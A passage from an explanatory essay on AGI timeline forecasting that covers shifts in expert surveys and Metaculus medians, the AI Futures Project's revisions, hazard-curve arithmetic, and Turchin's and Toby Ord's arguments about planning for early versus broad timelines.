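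New evidence probably explains much of the rest. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 waves, and 80,000 Hours takes the shift as a sign that its success surprised researchers as much as everyone else. One of the survey's smaller questions supports this. In 2022, respondents expected that AI wouldn't be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they said 2025, though 80,000 Hours suggests AI may already have been able to do it by then. People who have seen a system beat their forecast for one task have reason to revise their forecasts for others. But nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, and the respondents were not the same in every wave.

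### Medians that moved both ways

The median forecast for Metaculus' main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has changed direction more than once. By February 2025, it had fallen to April 2030. It then moved later, to July 2032 in a copy of the question from August 2025 and to June 2033 by the end of October, as displayed beside a related question by Anthony (2020). By March 2026, it had moved back to September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

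| Date of copy | 25% | Median | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| August 2025 | November 2027 | July 2032 | December 2041 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| March 2026 | not shown | September 2032 | not shown |

The median date moved 38 months later in 2025, and the time that passed without AGI probably explains less than half of that delay. The February quartiles resemble those of a heavy-tailed curve on which the median is three times as far away as the 25% date, and the 75% date is three times as far away as the median. The actual ratios were 3.1 and 2.6. On such a curve, eight and a half months without AGI would delay the median by about 17 months (our arithmetic). Disappointing news may explain some of the remaining delay, as may turnover among the participants, whose number grew from 1,499 to 1,741 between February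 and August.

The move from June 2033 back to September 2032 must have come from new evidence, new participants or changed models, because waiting alone cannot move the date earlier.

For an easier target, the passage of time without arrival might explain the entire delay in the forecast. In December 2024, the median for Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was December 2026. By early 2026 it was April 2028, according to Longterm Wiki. The median moved back 16 months in a little over a year, which is about what a constant or falling hazard would produce without any other news.

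#### One group's revisions

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes reasons for its revisions, so readers can see what kind of change each one was. Its best-known member, Daniel Kokotajlo, first moved his median for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The group kept 2027 in the scenario partly because he still considered it the single most likely year.

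In April 2026 he moved in the other direction. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than give up AI for coding. His median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. They list several reasons:

- They added results for newly released systems and switched to METR's updated task set.
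- Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4.
- Having been impressed by one new system, he also lowered the time horizon he thought necessary, from three years to one.

The last of these is a change to the model, even though a new system prompted it. Cutting the requirement to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new pace. In a simple trend model, that would be more than a third of the total shift (our arithmetic).

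In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added methods based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on company revenue, and their dates became slightly earlier. They had worried that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would be long enough to automate coding.

The largest change came in November. In a report, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

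All of them now expect that in 2027 a company will be able to do better with only automated researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

If an outcome had a 4% chance under one model and a 40% chance under a rival, seeing it happen raises the odds of the rival relative to the first model tenfold. A large revision was therefore reasonable if METR's estimate is right. But that estimate is very uncertain, and at the lower end of its range the result would be much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues published quickly, warn that their modelling may contain errors, and have not settled on why their earlier model was wrong.

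#### How slowly the evidence separates the curves

The three curves with a 20-year median all give a 50% chance of no AGI in the first 20 years, so reaching that point without AGI would not help show which curve is right. The curves separate clearly only after the median. The chance of 50 years without AGI is 29% on the heavy-tailed curve, 18% with a constant hazard and 1% on the corrected logistic curve (our arithmetic).

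Ordinary progress can be almost as uninformative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group predicted the year's developments slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about how soon such scores will lead to AGI.

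### Planning for the earliest plausible date

Turchin also argues against using the median as a deadline. If a theory of AI safety is ready only at the median date, AGI will have arrived first in half of all cases. Being late could be fatal, assuming that superintelligent AI without the right goals would be a global catastrophe. He therefore proposes the 5% date, or in one place the 10% date, as the deadline.

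Turchin considers a stricter standard, on which even the smallest risk of global catastrophe is unacceptable. On his straight-line reading of the 2016 survey, the chance of AGI the next day was already 0.003%, too high by that standard. But little could be done by the next day, and rushed measures such as attempts to ban AI might damage slower work that would do more good. He therefore compromises on a 5% threshold, which gave a date of 2022 when applied to the survey. That year passed without AGI, but if forecasts are well calibrated, AGI should fail to arrive by 95% of the dates to which they assign a 5% chance.

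The choice of curve matters more for this rule than for almost any other use of a forecast. The three curves have the same median, but their 10% dates are 2.2 years away with the heavy tail, 3.0 with the constant hazard and 7.5 with the corrected logistic curve. Their 5% dates are 1.1, 1.5 and 4.5 years away, respectively (our arithmetic). Survey answers are rounded too coarsely to show which curve is right.

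Applying the rule every year creates another problem. With a constant hazard, the 5% date is always 18 months away, so someone who prepared only for that date would never begin a three-year project, even though it would have a 90% chance of finishing before AGI (our arithmetic). The bridge in Turchin's analogy doesn't have this problem, because its engineers can strengthen or close it at any time. His argument gives a good reason to prepare for early arrival, but it doesn't justify planning only for the earliest date.

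### Broad timelines

In Forethought's 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution rather than a choice between short and long timelines. Someone confident in a narrow range must think equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but Ord points out that they do about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person can judge all their evidence.

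Ord adds that many forecasters already have broad distributions, including those known for a single date. Kokotajlo's curve for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it will have arrived by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. A policymaker who heard only "four years" would miss most of this spread. Ord divides the forecast by American presidential term: a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later.

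Ord also compares three 2023 forecasts of when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs, made by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Epoch AI co-founder Ege Erdil. The three curves have different medians but the same general shape, and they overlap a good deal. Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast later, and Erdil has moved his earlier. Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years.

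The hazard in these curves rises and then falls, so they are neither exponential nor logistic. Ord's dates imply an average hazard of 3.5% a year for the first 3 years, 6.5% from then until the median and 1.8% over the following 88 years. Kokotajlo's hazard goes from about 11% in the first year to 20% in the next three and less than 8% afterwards (our arithmetic). Mixing fast and slow scenarios, or one's own view with other people's longer timelines, produces such a curve.

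Disagreement among experts justifies some breadth in a forecast, but it doesn't determine how much. Experts who share data and social circles may all be wrong in the same direction, so even a mixture of their curves may be too narrow. However, a forecaster with good reason to trust one model should give the others less weight, and their curve will be narrower than Ord's.

#### Early preparation and slow projects

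Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival. He worries that some people who already work on AI risk may be making the opposite mistake by betting on early arrival. He notes that by 2035 the world could have different political leaders, leading AI companies and geopolitical order. Plans that depend on the details of today's world would then be much less useful. Founding a research field or training students takes years but can have a very large effect.

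The curve determines how much to discount projects that take years to pay off. A book needs about five years to have an impact, and Ord gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value. On Kokotajlo's curve it would keep less than half. Ord accepts another reason to favour immediate work, that fewer people are working on AI safety now than will be later. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off should still choose it about half the time.

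A common reply is that most people should still focus on short timelines, even if the distribution is broad. Early arrival is probably more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little. Work aimed at early arrival may also remain useful if AI comes late, while slow projects are often useless if it comes early. People who take this view also tend to think early arrival is more likely, giving, for example, a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years.

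Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, as Ord thinks, and each kind of work is useful only in the case it is meant for. Work aimed at early arrival must then be four times as effective as slow work to be equally valuable. With a 50% chance, equal effectiveness would be enough. But if work aimed at early arrival keeps half its value when AI comes late, it needs to be only 1.3 times as effective, even at Ord's 20% (our arithmetic). The dispute therefore depends less on the timeline curve than on how much of today's urgent work would still be useful in the very different world Ord describes for 2035.
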